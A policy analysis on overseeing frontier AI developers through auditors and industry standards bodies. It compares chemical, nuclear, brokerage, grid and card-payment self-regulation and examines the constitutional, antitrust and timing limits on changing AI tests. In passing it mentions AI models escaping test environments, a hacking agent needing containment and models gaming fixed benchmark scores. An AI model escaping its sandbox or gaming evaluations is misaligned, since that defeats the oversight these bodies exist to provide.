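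*OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*, an article on the Russian technology site The Geek, reports that the terms of Apollo's audit let OpenAI withhold information for security, technical or commercial reasons. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential data and some evidence from its two public reports, but cannot suppress a conclusion because it is unfavourable. If that account is right, readers would learn Apollo's verdict but might not be able to judge how well the evidence supported it.

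Brundage and colleagues would make auditors disclose their financial ties, and would impose a waiting period on people who move between auditing and the industry, in either direction. Standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also want research into payment methods that make auditors less dependent on their clients. For example, a standards body could collect the fees and assign the auditors. Contributors to the paper include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would gain influence and possibly income if audits became compulsory, so their interests deserve some scrutiny as well.

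### Who decides that an auditor is competent

Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for auditors, with several tiers and specialty endorsements. A non-profit "auditor of auditors" would oversee the programme, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American listed companies. The government would have final approval of this body's standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

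Much of a standards body's work would be procedural. It could check an auditor's qualifications, finances, security and record-keeping without knowing how to contain a hacking agent. SAFA, the body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning, could therefore set auditor qualifications fairly quickly. Speed matters because the Accord's signatories agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December, according to CNA.

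An endorsement in cybersecurity is harder to grant this way. To test whether an auditor can recognise a bad sandbox, the certifying body has to show the auditor some sandboxes and already know which are bad. That requires a substantive judgement, even if the body never writes a technical rule for developers. Two auditors with the same degrees and equally tidy files could reach opposite verdicts on OpenAI's package server, and a body that could check only their paperwork would have to accredit both.

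Escapes from test environments seem common enough for auditors to build a track record, and METR's proposed incident logs and investigations would supply the evidence. An endorsement in biological weapons would instead require planted weaknesses or some other technical examination, which somebody would have to write.

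## What happened when other industries made this choice?

Chemical manufacturers, nuclear operators, stockbrokers, electric utilities and card companies have set up bodies to write rules for their own industries. These rules vary widely in how much technical content they include. The table lists the bodies roughly from the most procedural to the most prescriptive.

| Body or standard | What its rules mainly fix | Who can punish a breach |
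|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care (chemicals) | Management practices | The trade association, by expelling a member |
| INPO (nuclear power) | Criteria for running a plant well | An insurer, through premiums; a government regulator, by closing the plant |
| FINRA (brokers) | Conduct towards customers and markets, and a duty to supervise staff | FINRA and the SEC |
| NERC (electric grid) | Technical requirements for running and protecting the grid | NERC, its regional partners and a federal commission |
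| PCI DSS (card payments) | Specific security controls | Card companies and banks |

### Management codes without penalties

US chemical companies adopted Responsible Care in October 1989, when few people trusted them. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. During that decade, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The researcher Jennifer Nash finds that trade associations regulate their members' environmental practices only in industries that the public considers dangerous or untrustworthy.

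Every member of the chemical industry's main trade association had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) explains that the codes set standards for inputs but not for outputs. For example, the pollution code required companies to keep reducing waste but did not say by how much. A company could comply by redesigning a production line or using less paper in its offices.

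Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. Nobody outside the company had to check it. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote. It was cautious partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors may punish one another.

King and Lenox tested the programme with government data on toxic emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by the smallest spill that triggers an emergency report. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

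Members were dirtier than comparable companies when the programme began, and then improved more slowly. The slower improvement is less certain, because it was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, though that test relied on only the few companies that joined or left during the period. The whole industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half, but after 1990 members improved no faster than before, while other companies sped up. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully at the start, which would have made them look worse than they were.

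King and Lenox suggest that membership can act as a "smoke screen". A careless company could join, look much like the careful ones, and face less pressure from customers and campaigners.

*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) reached a harsher conclusion. It followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to separate the effect of Responsible Care from the kind of company that joins it, partly by using membership of the trade association before the programme existed, which predicts who took part. It estimates that the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants. Pollution across all plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase cancelled roughly four years of that decline.

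The results for accidents were better. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, found that the programme made members' plants safer. A likely reason is that pollution mostly harms the neighbours, while an explosion also destroys the company's own plant. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, a company will carry out a safety plan without a regulator if it gains from doing so. Voluntary procedures for AI may likewise prevent accidents that are expensive for the developer but do little about harm to everyone else.

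By 2002 the association had replaced the codes with a management system and added a security programme with outside verification, according to a defence of Responsible Care in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Outside certification became compulsory for every member in 2005 (*Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*). Certifiers check the management system, which still doesn't set a level of pollution. The pollution studies cover only the years before certification, so they can't show whether it helped.

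Of the planned AI bodies, SAFA looks most like early Responsible Care, because companies with a shared reputation would write its rules and no law would enforce them. A dozen developers could watch one another more easily than the chemical association's 180 or so members could. But King and Lenox could expose the chemical industry's problem only because federal law made plants report their emissions in pounds. Nobody keeps a comparable public count of the harm or risk from each frontier developer, so a similar failure in AI could go unnoticed for much longer.

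### Planning required by law

Responsible Care was both procedural and voluntary, so either feature could explain its poor record on pollution. Fourteen US states tried compulsory procedures. Their laws, including the Massachusetts one that Coglianese and Lazer describe, required factories to plan how to use or release fewer toxic chemicals but did not prescribe a method or a target.

*Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared factories in these states with factories elsewhere, using yearly data on just over 31,000 plants. This is a stronger design than comparing members with non-members, because the state decided which plants had to plan. Plants under the laws reduced their toxic releases more and were more likely to change their production to create less waste. *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* (Coglianese and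 Nash) puts the difference in releases at nearly 60,000 pounds per plant.

The gain seems to have faded about six years after a state adopted its law. Factories may have used up the cheap savings in their first few plans.

Some of the reported improvement may not be real. A plant that uses slightly less of a chemical can fall below the reporting threshold, and its remaining releases disappear from the records. Stavins and Miller report in *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure* that this could account for up to 40 percent of the apparent decline in Massachusetts. Bennear looked for changes in how many chemicals plants reported, but the exact size of the effect remains uncertain because of this problem.

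Bui and Kapon (2011), in *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, also found a benefit. They studied nearly 6,500 factories over 16 years and estimated that state pollution-prevention programmes cut yearly releases by 11 to 15 percent. The programmes included technical advice and training as well as penalties for not reporting, so the study doesn't directly test planning laws. The penalties and filing fees affected only chemicals that regulators could easily monitor.

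According to Coglianese and Nash, the results of procedural schemes in general range from clearly positive to nonexistent. In one survey, manufacturers that had set up environmental management systems because their customers demanded it reported better energy use, more recycling and fewer spills, but no difference on other measures. In a voluntary government programme for metal finishers, many of the improvements had happened before the programme began. Coglianese and Nash think such schemes deserve more use but are too unreliable to be society's main protection.

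They also report doubts that planning alone can persuade a company to make a large investment. This matters for frontier AI because some safeguards, such as OpenAI's new monitoring, are expensive. A duty to plan might lead a developer to find and cheaply fix a badly configured server, but it probably wouldn't persuade the developer to pay for monitoring like OpenAI's.

Another weakness of the comparison with AI is that the best evidence for procedural rules comes from a field where regulators could have used outcome-based rules instead. Stavins and Miller agree with Coglianese and Lazer that procedural rules suit risks that are hard to measure, as many of frontier AI's are, but Bennear could study planning laws only because chemical releases can be measured.

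### Inspection by peers

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year the nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that runs an American power reactor belongs to it. INPO publishes criteria for running a plant well, including criteria for maintenance, training and responding to alarms. Roughly every two years, a team that includes experienced staff from other utilities visits each plant, watches people work and grades the plant.

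INPO's criteria leave many technical choices to the plant, but its inspectors judge how well the plant runs, not just whether it has the right documents. They can do this without a numerical limit for everything because they run similar reactors. An AI body could borrow engineers from rival developers to do the same, though those engineers would see valuable trade secrets. Utilities had much less to fear from such visits because they mostly served separate regions.

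INPO cannot fine its members, but it shares the grades privately with the industry's chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant has to face the others. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency with its own binding rules, can close a plant. King and Lenox report that INPO twice gave the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

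INPO privately criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without success. In 1987, the NRC shut the reactors because operators were sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that management's response was inadequate, and the company's two top executives soon left. The board may well have listened because the government had already closed the plant.

American reactors produced about 56 percent of their maximum output in 1980 and about 90 percent in 2002, partly because they had fewer unplanned shutdowns. The political scientist Joseph Rees, who wrote the best-known history of INPO, credits it with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. But the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience, so nobody can say how much of the improvement INPO caused. Inspectors from both INPO and the NRC also missed a serious problem at the Davis-Besse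 plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid over several years, leaving only a thin inner lining.

King and Lenox suggest that INPO may have done better than Responsible Care because the nuclear industry had few companies, weak competition and a powerful regulator in the NRC. Frontier AI has even fewer companies, but they compete fiercely. Federal law also makes every reactor owner contribute to compensation after a severe accident at any plant. Frontier AI developers don't have to pay for a rival's accident, although a catastrophe would probably bring new restrictions on the whole industry.

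### Brokers and the duty to supervise

FINRA dates from 2007, but its main predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), began work in 1939. FINRA's rules contain many specific requirements. For example, a customer who borrows money from a broker to buy shares must normally keep a stake worth at least 25 percent of the shares' value.

FINRA also has a procedural rule, *3110. Supervision*, which requires each firm to write procedures for supervising its staff, put qualified people in charge, and have a system "reasonably designed" to achieve compliance with securities law and FINRA's other rules. An examiner can therefore ask whether a firm's procedures would catch a broker who breaks the 25 percent rule. An AI body with only procedural rules could copy this requirement almost word for word, but its examiners would have no equivalent of the 25 percent rule to check the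 procedures against.

Detailed rules did not prevent a scandal at NASD, which both owned the Nasdaq stock market and policed its dealers. Dealers could quote prices in eighths of a dollar, but in 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that for 70 of 100 heavily traded stocks, dealers almost never used odd eighths. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, when it could have been 12.5 cents. An investor who bought and later sold 1,000 shares would pay an extra $125.

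The economists found the pattern in price records, without access to the dealers' files. In 1996 the SEC censured NASD for failing to police its market properly, and NASD agreed to spend an extra $100 million over five years on surveillance and enforcement. It also separated its regulatory arm from the business of running Nasdaq. NASD already had the authority to act against dealers who kept prices apart, so it failed more because it lacked the will and the right organisation than because it lacked rules.

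When Bernard Madoff's fraud collapsed in December 2008, his customers' statements showed about $65 billion, most of which did not exist. NASD and later FINRA had examined his brokerage, but they had no authority over his investment advisory business, where the fraud took place. FINRA's own review still found that its examiners had come across facts they should have pursued. The SEC did have authority over the advisory business and had received detailed warnings, but its inspector general found that it never took the basic step of checking Madoff's supposed trades with an independent party.

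In 1975, long before either scandal, Congress gave the SEC much stronger powers to approve and change the rules of the brokers' SROs. This increased government control over the content of the rules but didn't ensure that anybody checked whether Madoff's documents were accurate.

The comparison with AI is closest on capture, since NASD was too close to the dealers it policed and leading developers would have great influence over an AI body. It is weaker on rule-writing, because FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms whose basic offences, such as lying to customers or trading with their money, change slowly. Trades also leave records with other companies, so an examiner can check whether one took place. When a developer runs a test on its own servers, it may hold the only record.

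### A supervisor that rejected a vague procedure

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) began as a voluntary council after a blackout in 1965. In August 2003, overgrown trees touched power lines in Ohio and an alarm system failed, causing a blackout that affected about 50 million people. Congress then authorized binding standards, which took effect in 2007. NERC writes them, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves and helps enforce them.

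Many of NERC's standards are specific. For example, they set the minimum distance between trees and power lines at each voltage, and require companies to check for relevant security patches at least every 35 days. Fines could initially reach $1 million a day for each violation, and in 2019 one company agreed to pay $10 million for 127 violations of the cybersecurity standards.

NERC tried to make those standards more flexible. Under its draft of version 5, utilities had to carry out 17 requirements in a way that would "identify, assess, and correct" their own deficiencies. NERC wanted to end a "zero tolerance" approach under which any small lapse was a violation. For example, if a utility had 24 hours to cancel a departing employee's access and took 25, it could argue that it had complied as long as it found the delay and fixed the cause.

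In Order No. 791 of 2013, FERC supported NERC's aim but told it to remove the wording. According to NERC's *Consideration of Issues and Directives* (2014), FERC found it unclear what utilities would have to do, how they would do it, and how anyone would enforce it. The wording also lacked the definitions and guidance needed to tell a successful programme of internal controls from an inadequate one, as Akin Gump's *FERC Accepts Revisions to Cybersecurity Reliability Standards, Orders Further Revisions* explains. FERC approved the revised standards in January 2016. They removed the wording from all 17 requirements and strengthened security controls for less critical equipment, according to FERC's *Revised Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards* (2016).

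FERC's objection also applies to the White House Accord. "Robust internal controls" is at least as vague as the phrase FERC rejected, and the accord's signatories have no supervisor to reject it. But FERC objected only to wording that made internal controls impossible to judge, not to the controls themselves. NERC could still treat minor, corrected lapses leniently when it enforced the rules, without making the requirements vague.

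Specific rules also caused problems. NERC wrote its cybersecurity definitions with separate physical machines in mind, but a single server can run many virtual machines, each acting as a separate computer. In July 2024, NERC asked for approval of eleven revised standards and four new definitions to cover virtual machines, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). The changes will take effect only in 2028, though virtual machines were already common in ordinary data centres in the 2000s.

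North America has not had another blackout as large as the one in 2003, but NERC's binding standards did not cover every danger. Cold weather caused power cuts in Texas in 2011, and federal and NERC investigators recommended better protection for power plants. Many plants didn't follow the advice, and in February 2021 another freeze left millions of Texans without power and killed more than 200 people. NERC introduced its first binding standards on preparing plants for cold weather after the 2021 freeze.

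The cybersecurity standards are harder to judge. Hackers haven't caused a major American blackout, but that could be due to the standards, the utilities' own efforts or a lack of attackers willing to try. An industry body for AI would have the same difficulty telling whether its standards work, and AI changes much faster than electrical transformers and power lines. Strict rules are also easier for many utilities to accept because they can pass the cost of compliance on to customers who have no other supplier.

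### Prescribed controls with another way to comply

Every business that handles payment cards has to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). The card companies published it in 2004, and two years later five of them, including Visa and Mastercard, set up a council to maintain it. The standard has twelve main requirements, divided into hundreds of specific ones. For instance, businesses must install patches for critical flaws within a month and have an approved company scan their internet-facing systems every three months.

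No government agency supervises the council. The card companies enforce the standard through contracts. They can penalise a shop's bank, which passes the cost on to the shop, and the shop can ultimately lose the right to accept cards. This arrangement gives a private body real power over businesses that are not its members, which is rare. SAFA could gain similar power if cloud providers or large customers refused to deal with developers that ignored its rules.

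Companies that passed an assessment were not always secure. An assessor approved Heartland Payment Systems in April 2008, and the company later discovered that hackers had stolen data on about 130 million cards. The retailer Target passed its assessment in September 2013 and lost data on 40 million cards before Christmas. Target's security software had raised alarms, but staff did not act on them. Similarly, OpenAI's staff let a test continue after an alarm in June 2026.

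In 2009 a Visa executive said that no breached company had yet proved to be compliant with the payment card security standard at the time of its breach. This is weaker support for the standard than it sounds, because investigators who search hundreds of controls after a break-in will usually find one that had lapsed. Compliance lapses easily. Verizon, which assesses companies against the standard, found that the share meeting every requirement at an interim check fell from about 55 percent in 2016 to 28 percent in 2019.

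Version 4.0 of the payment card industry's data security standard (PCI DSS), published in March 2022, lets companies meet each eligible requirement by either using a prescribed control or designing their own to achieve the stated objective. For passwords, the prescribed control is a minimum of 12 characters, and the objective is to prevent an attacker from discovering the password by repeated guessing. A company that designs its own control must analyse the risk, document the control and show that it works. The assessor must then devise suitable tests for it. Small businesses that assess themselves cannot use this option.

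The option keeps a clear rule for companies that want one and lets others try something better. But an assessor may not understand an unfamiliar method. *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* (2020) describes how builders in New Zealand began using cheaper new materials after the country replaced prescriptive building rules with performance-based ones. Regulators had too little experience to know whether those materials would keep water out. The materials let water in, and the damage put several thousand homes and apartment buildings at risk of collapse.

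A similar arrangement could suit some security rules for frontier AI, such as those for protecting model weights, but it would be much harder to use for dangerous capabilities. Everyone agrees on what a stolen card number is, and fraudulent charges usually show up soon after the theft. Someone assessing a developer's custom safeguard against biological weapons would have no agreed objective to judge it against and no quick feedback on whether it worked.

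### Comparing the five

The type of rule does not explain the results by itself. INPO and Responsible Care both left companies much freedom, but INPO had skilled inspectors and the backing of an insurer and the NRC, while Responsible Care relied on self-assessment. NASD had detailed rules and a federal supervisor, and still failed to stop its dealers from keeping the gap between buying and selling prices wide. In several cases the most useful check came from information that the regulated company did not control. Price records exposed the Nasdaq dealers and emissions data the chemical companies, but nobody checked Madoff's trades against anyone else's records.

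The bodies at both ends of the table later moved towards the middle. Chemical companies accepted outside certification, and the card companies' council gave businesses more freedom. Neither change proves that a mixture works best, because companies may have wanted certification to help their reputation, and they may have wanted flexibility to save money.

Only the chemical industry allows a reasonable comparison between members and non-members. All nuclear operators have joined INPO, and brokers and utilities generally have to follow the rules of FINRA and NERC, so researchers cannot see how similar companies would have behaved without these bodies. The cases also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of any one difference. Even if only four features mattered (the type of rule, the strength of penalties, the amount of competition and the pace of technical change), and each had only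 two possible values, there would be 16 combinations and only five cases.

Thomas and Hassabis want something like a limit on what AI models may be able to do, and none of the five bodies sets such a limit for products. American fuel economy standards are closer. The government sets a number for carmakers to meet, and it fined those that missed it until Congress cut the fine to zero in 2025. *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* reports that actual fuel economy followed the standards closely. But the government set no new requirements between the end of the first round, in the 1980s for cars, and the early 2000s. Manufacturers used better engines to build faster, heavier vehicles rather than save fuel, and redesigned large cars to count as light trucks, which had an easier target. If AI models had to meet a fixed score, developers might similarly improve whatever the test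 doesn't measure or build models that fall just outside the rule.

The history is least helpful on speed. NERC's revised rules on virtual machines will take effect nearly four years after NERC submitted them. In that time, the length of tasks AI models can complete would grow about 80-fold at METR's long-run doubling rate, and more than 2,000-fold at its recent rate.

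## How quickly can a private body lawfully change its rules?

A federal commission has to approve each new NERC standard before it takes effect, which is part of the reason NERC's rules on virtual machines are taking so long. American law requires some step of this kind whenever a private body writes rules that bind companies. A body that only publishes advice can change it without permission. But if a developer can lose the right to sell a model because of a test score, the government has to have control over the test, so changing it takes longer.

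### What the Constitution requires

The private nondelegation doctrine is the constitutional rule that a private body may not make binding law without adequate government control. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) traces it to two disputes about coal. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the largest coal producers and their workers could agree on wages and hours that bound smaller producers. Four years later it upheld a scheme in which boards of producers still proposed minimum prices, but a federal commission decided whether to approve, reject or change them.

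In June 2025 the Court accepted a light form of this control. A private company forecasts the costs of a federal telephone subsidy, and the Federal Communications Commission uses the forecasts to set what phone companies pay. Opponents complained that the commission rubber-stamps the figures. The Court replied that it was enough if private proposals "cannot go into effect without an agency's say-so, regardless of how freely given". This seems to mean that an official must approve an AI standards body's new test but could do so the day it is proposed.

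Horse racing is the most recent precedent for a new SRO. In 2020 Congress had a private corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, write and enforce national rules on doping and track safety under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). At first the FTC had to approve any rule that was consistent with the law, even if it thought the rule unwise. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck this down in 2022. Within weeks Congress gave the FTC power to rewrite the authority's rules. The Fifth, Sixth and Eighth Circuits have since upheld the authority's rulemaking process, according to TDN's *Sixth Circuit Affirms HISA's Constitutionality A Second Time*.

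The courts disagree about the authority's enforcement powers. It can open investigations, impose fines and sue in federal court without asking the FTC first. In June, the Fifth Circuit (2026) reissued an earlier ruling against these powers. It objected that a penalty takes effect immediately unless a judge or the FTC pauses it, and that an accused person may settle before any official looks at the case. The Sixth Circuit had upheld the same powers in December 2025. It reasoned that officials can review every sanction, and that the FTC could require the authority to ask permission before it acts.

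Both sides have asked the Supreme Court to decide, and so has the US government. According to the Congressional Research Service, those petitions were pending on 8 September 2026. In June, the Eighth Circuit had not yet ruled again, and Mondaq's *HISA Federal Litigation Update* reported that the law remained in effect, though an injunction still blocked its enforcement in Louisiana.

FINRA faced a similar challenge when it tried to expel a brokerage, Alpine Securities, through an expedited procedure. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that FINRA could not expel Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the merits or Alpine's time to request a review had run out, according to Stradley Ronon's *D.C. Circuit Ruling*. The court thought Alpine would probably win its private nondelegation claim. Alpine wanted broader relief, but in June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear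 its appeal, according to Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025).

In April 2026, District Judge Beryl Howell dismissed Alpine's lawsuit. She ruled for FINRA on seven of eight claims, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*. She said the firms would have to bring the eighth, a claim to a jury trial, directly in an appeals court (Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers’ Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026)).

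In these cases, courts have been fairly relaxed about private bodies that draft technical rules for an agency to approve, and more worried about those that investigate and punish. Neither side of the debate over substantive and procedural rules for AI has stressed this distinction. A body that only enforced each developer's own framework would write no technical rules, but it would still need some of the powers the Fifth Circuit objects to, so limiting it to procedures would not make it constitutionally safe.

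### Two objections to a FINRA for AI

In *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, Morgan (2026), a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, a group that favours free markets, argues that FINRA is unconstitutional and that an AI version would be too. The Constitution's Appointments Clause requires federal officers to be appointed in a particular way, usually by presidential nomination and Senate confirmation, and Morgan argues that FINRA's staff enforce federal law without such appointments. Closer supervision by the SEC would not answer this objection.

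Howell rejected the same argument in Alpine's case because she considers FINRA a private entity. Her ruling is only one district court's, and other challenges to FINRA are pending. An AI body's status would also depend on its design. In 1995 the Supreme Court treated Amtrak, the passenger railway, as part of the government because Congress had created it by statute for public purposes and the government kept permanent power to appoint most of its directors.

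Thomas would avoid most of these features. In his April design, the supervising agency would recognise the existing Frontier Model Forum as the SRO, so Congress wouldn't have to create a new corporation. In July he proposed letting the agency veto board candidates but not choose them, though he also suggested that the law might name the first independent directors. Congress would have to control the body enough to satisfy the nondelegation doctrine, but not so much that it became part of the government.

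The Cato Institute is more concerned, and expects an AI body to lose the speed that justified creating it. It recalls that William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC in the 1930s, wanted exchanges to regulate themselves while the government kept a loaded shotgun "behind the door". Gaps in self-regulation led Congress to strengthen the SEC's powers in 1975, and Cato expects government oversight of an AI body to grow similarly. If the body's decisions can keep a product worth billions of dollars off the market, Cato argues, courts and politicians will demand approvals, appeals and hearings.

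Cato would instead charter several small private bodies, each under an agency that already knows the subject. For example, the Department of Health and Human Services could supervise a body for biological risks. CAISI would set the capability thresholds and a minimum level of testing for all of them. The private bodies could update their tests continuously. An agency could punish a developer or block a model, but a private body could do so only after an independent agency review.

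Thomas accepts that the government must have the final say, but thinks the law can limit the delay. The law could require the agency to decide on rules within months and give reasons that a court could review, and it could confine the agency's edits to listed subjects. An agency supervising a dozen developers would also have far fewer rule changes to read than the SEC does.

Cato's warning seems right about sanctions, because a company facing the loss of a major product should get a hearing. It is less convincing about tests, since approving new test questions may need only a competent official's signature. Splitting the regulator would also cause delays. A general-purpose model might need clearance from each body, so if three took two weeks and the fourth took ten, the developer would wait ten weeks.

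### How existing bodies change a rule

The SEC reviews FINRA's rules on two tracks. A minor or uncontroversial change takes effect when FINRA publishes it, and the SEC then has 60 days to suspend it while the public comments. A major change needs public comment and SEC approval first, which Thomas says often takes a few months. By law the SEC has 45 days to approve it, reject it or start a closer examination, but extensions can bring the total to 240 days.

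Thomas would put updates to AI benchmarks on the fast track, but they might not qualify under the SEC's criteria. The SEC treats a change as uncontroversial only if it doesn't significantly affect investors or burden competition. An equivalent condition for AI would exclude any new test that one developer's model passes and another's fails. Congress would have to define minor changes more broadly, which would make the legal question about unreviewed changes harder.

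Neither track helps if the body doesn't want to change a rule. However, the energy regulator, FERC, can order NERC to propose a standard on a particular matter. It did so in March 2014, a year after gunmen damaged an electrical substation in California. FERC gave NERC 90 days to write a standard on physical security, and NERC finished in 77. FERC then took another six months to approve it, and the first duties began in October 2015, about 19 months after the order.

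FERC can send a poor standard back but cannot write its own, whereas the SEC can add to or delete from an SRO's rules. Thomas's plan combines the two powers by giving the SRO a deadline and letting the agency write the rule if the SRO misses it. He would also require public comment on the agency's request. The threat works only if the agency can write a usable test. If it lacks the staff to do so, the SRO has little reason to fear missing the deadline.

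### When rivals agree on a test

An unsupervised body, as SAFA is reported to be, has no nondelegation problem because it exercises no government power. It can replace a test as soon as its members agree, but their agreement might break antitrust law. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. *Governing AI Without Agencies*, a law article, calls antitrust the main legal limit on this kind of self-regulation.

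The risk grows as the companies agree to do more. A shared test is fairly safe if each company decides for itself how to act on the score. But even a technical standard can hurt a competitor. In 1980 steel companies recruited about 230 people to join a standards association and vote against allowing plastic pipes for electrical wiring. The proposal to allow them lost 394 to 390. The Supreme Court later held that a plastic-pipe maker could sue over the vote.

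An agreement not to release a model until it passes the test is riskier, because it affects what customers can buy and when. A joint slowdown is riskier still, and Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could see it as a deal to restrict output or slow innovation.

Agreements about safety can also stop companies from doing better than the minimum. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. AI developers that adopted a common safeguard and promised not to exceed it could face the same charge.

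Antitrust law therefore gives a voluntary body a reason to prefer procedural rules, because members agree on much less when each developer chooses its own tests and release dates. A supervised SRO could write common pass marks more safely if Congress protected it from antitrust claims.

#### The proposed exemptions

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act partly protects against antitrust damages. Companies that register a joint research project pay only actual damages if they lose an antitrust case, instead of the usual triple damages. A 2004 amendment extended this protection to standards organisations but not to the companies that take part in them.

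Thomas wants Congress to create an antitrust exception for safety coordination. Until then, he proposes a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which would need no new law. But the attorney general would first have to consult the FTC chairman and find that no less anticompetitive arrangement could achieve the agreement's purpose. The current chairman, Andrew Ferguson, would be hard to persuade.

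On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei requested a waiver that would let developers discuss joint limits on the pace of development. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours, according to Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026). By 7 October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

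Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began discussing a standards body before Amodei's public request, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*.

Officials were sceptical of an antitrust exemption but open to cooperation on safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Ferguson as saying, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law leaves room for safety work and said that any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting". Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said legitimate safety collaboration needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request a ruse.

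The Justice Department was reportedly considering new guidance. It can also review a specific plan in advance and say whether it would currently object. Woodward alluded to a 2014 policy statement that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. By analogy, developers could probably warn one another that the answers to a biological test had leaked. But according to Mondaq, the statement does not necessarily cover agreements on capabilities or release dates. Guidance also wouldn't stop a customer or competitor from suing. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking its contributors whether existing law was clear enough.

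### Replacing a biological-risk test

Suppose a rule requires extra safety tests for any model that scores above 50 percent on 300 questions about virology. Researchers then find the answers on a public website, and soon every new model scores above 90 percent. The score no longer separates a model that could help someone make a weapon from one that has only memorised the answers. Scientists have already prepared a replacement test that asks models to plan laboratory work and find mistakes in it, so the only remaining delay is the time the standards body needs to change the rule lawfully.

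If a statute specifies a test whose questions have leaked, legislators have to amend the statute to replace the test. California's SB 813 was introduced in 2025 and became law in September 2026, and Congress may not act at all. Elected politicians would have approved the new test, and its legal force would be clear, but its questions might also have leaked by the time it took effect.

An ordinary agency normally publishes a proposal, takes comments for a month or two, responds to the important ones, publishes a final rule and waits at least 30 days before enforcing it. With analysis and internal reviews, this often takes a year or more. An agency can skip the comments if it has good cause, such as an emergency, but courts interpret that exception narrowly. An agency also cannot adopt whatever test a private body is currently using, because a federal regulation that refers to an outside document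 normally covers only the edition the agency approved.

Lawsuits can delay a rule change by years. In 2024 the Department of Agriculture issued a rule to replace the horse industry's own inspectors at shows with inspectors it had authorised. A court struck down parts of the rule, and the department delayed the rest several times. Crnkovic reports in *USDA moves to scrap controversial 2024 Horse Protection Act rules* that in November 2026 the department proposed withdrawing what was left and keeping the industry's inspectors. This is an unusually bad case, but AI developers with billions of dollars at stake could also afford to sue.

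A supervised SRO could publish the new test on Monday and apply it the same day. The agency would have 60 days to suspend it while developers and outside scientists commented. But the planning tasks measure something different from the virology questions, so the SRO would need to replace the old limit of 50 percent. A developer could reasonably argue that this was a major change and belonged on the slower track.

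The SRO could handle this in two steps. It could immediately require every developer to run the new test and report the score, then send the new limit through full review over the next few months. The SRO could consider the reported scores when it chose the limit. Meanwhile, the agency could use its own powers against a model that looked exceptionally dangerous.

An **unsupervised body** could adopt the test and the limit within days, and could decide for itself whether to seek public comment. However, a developer could ignore both rules unless it had signed a contract to follow them. California's SB 53 would at most require developers to explain how they had used the test.

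| Route | Time from finished test to use | Legal force | Public say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislation | Often years, and perhaps never | Binding | Through elected representatives and hearings |
| Ordinary agency rule | Often a year or more, longer if courts intervene | Binding | Comments before the rule takes effect |
| Supervised SRO, full review | A few months | Binding | Comments before the rule takes effect |
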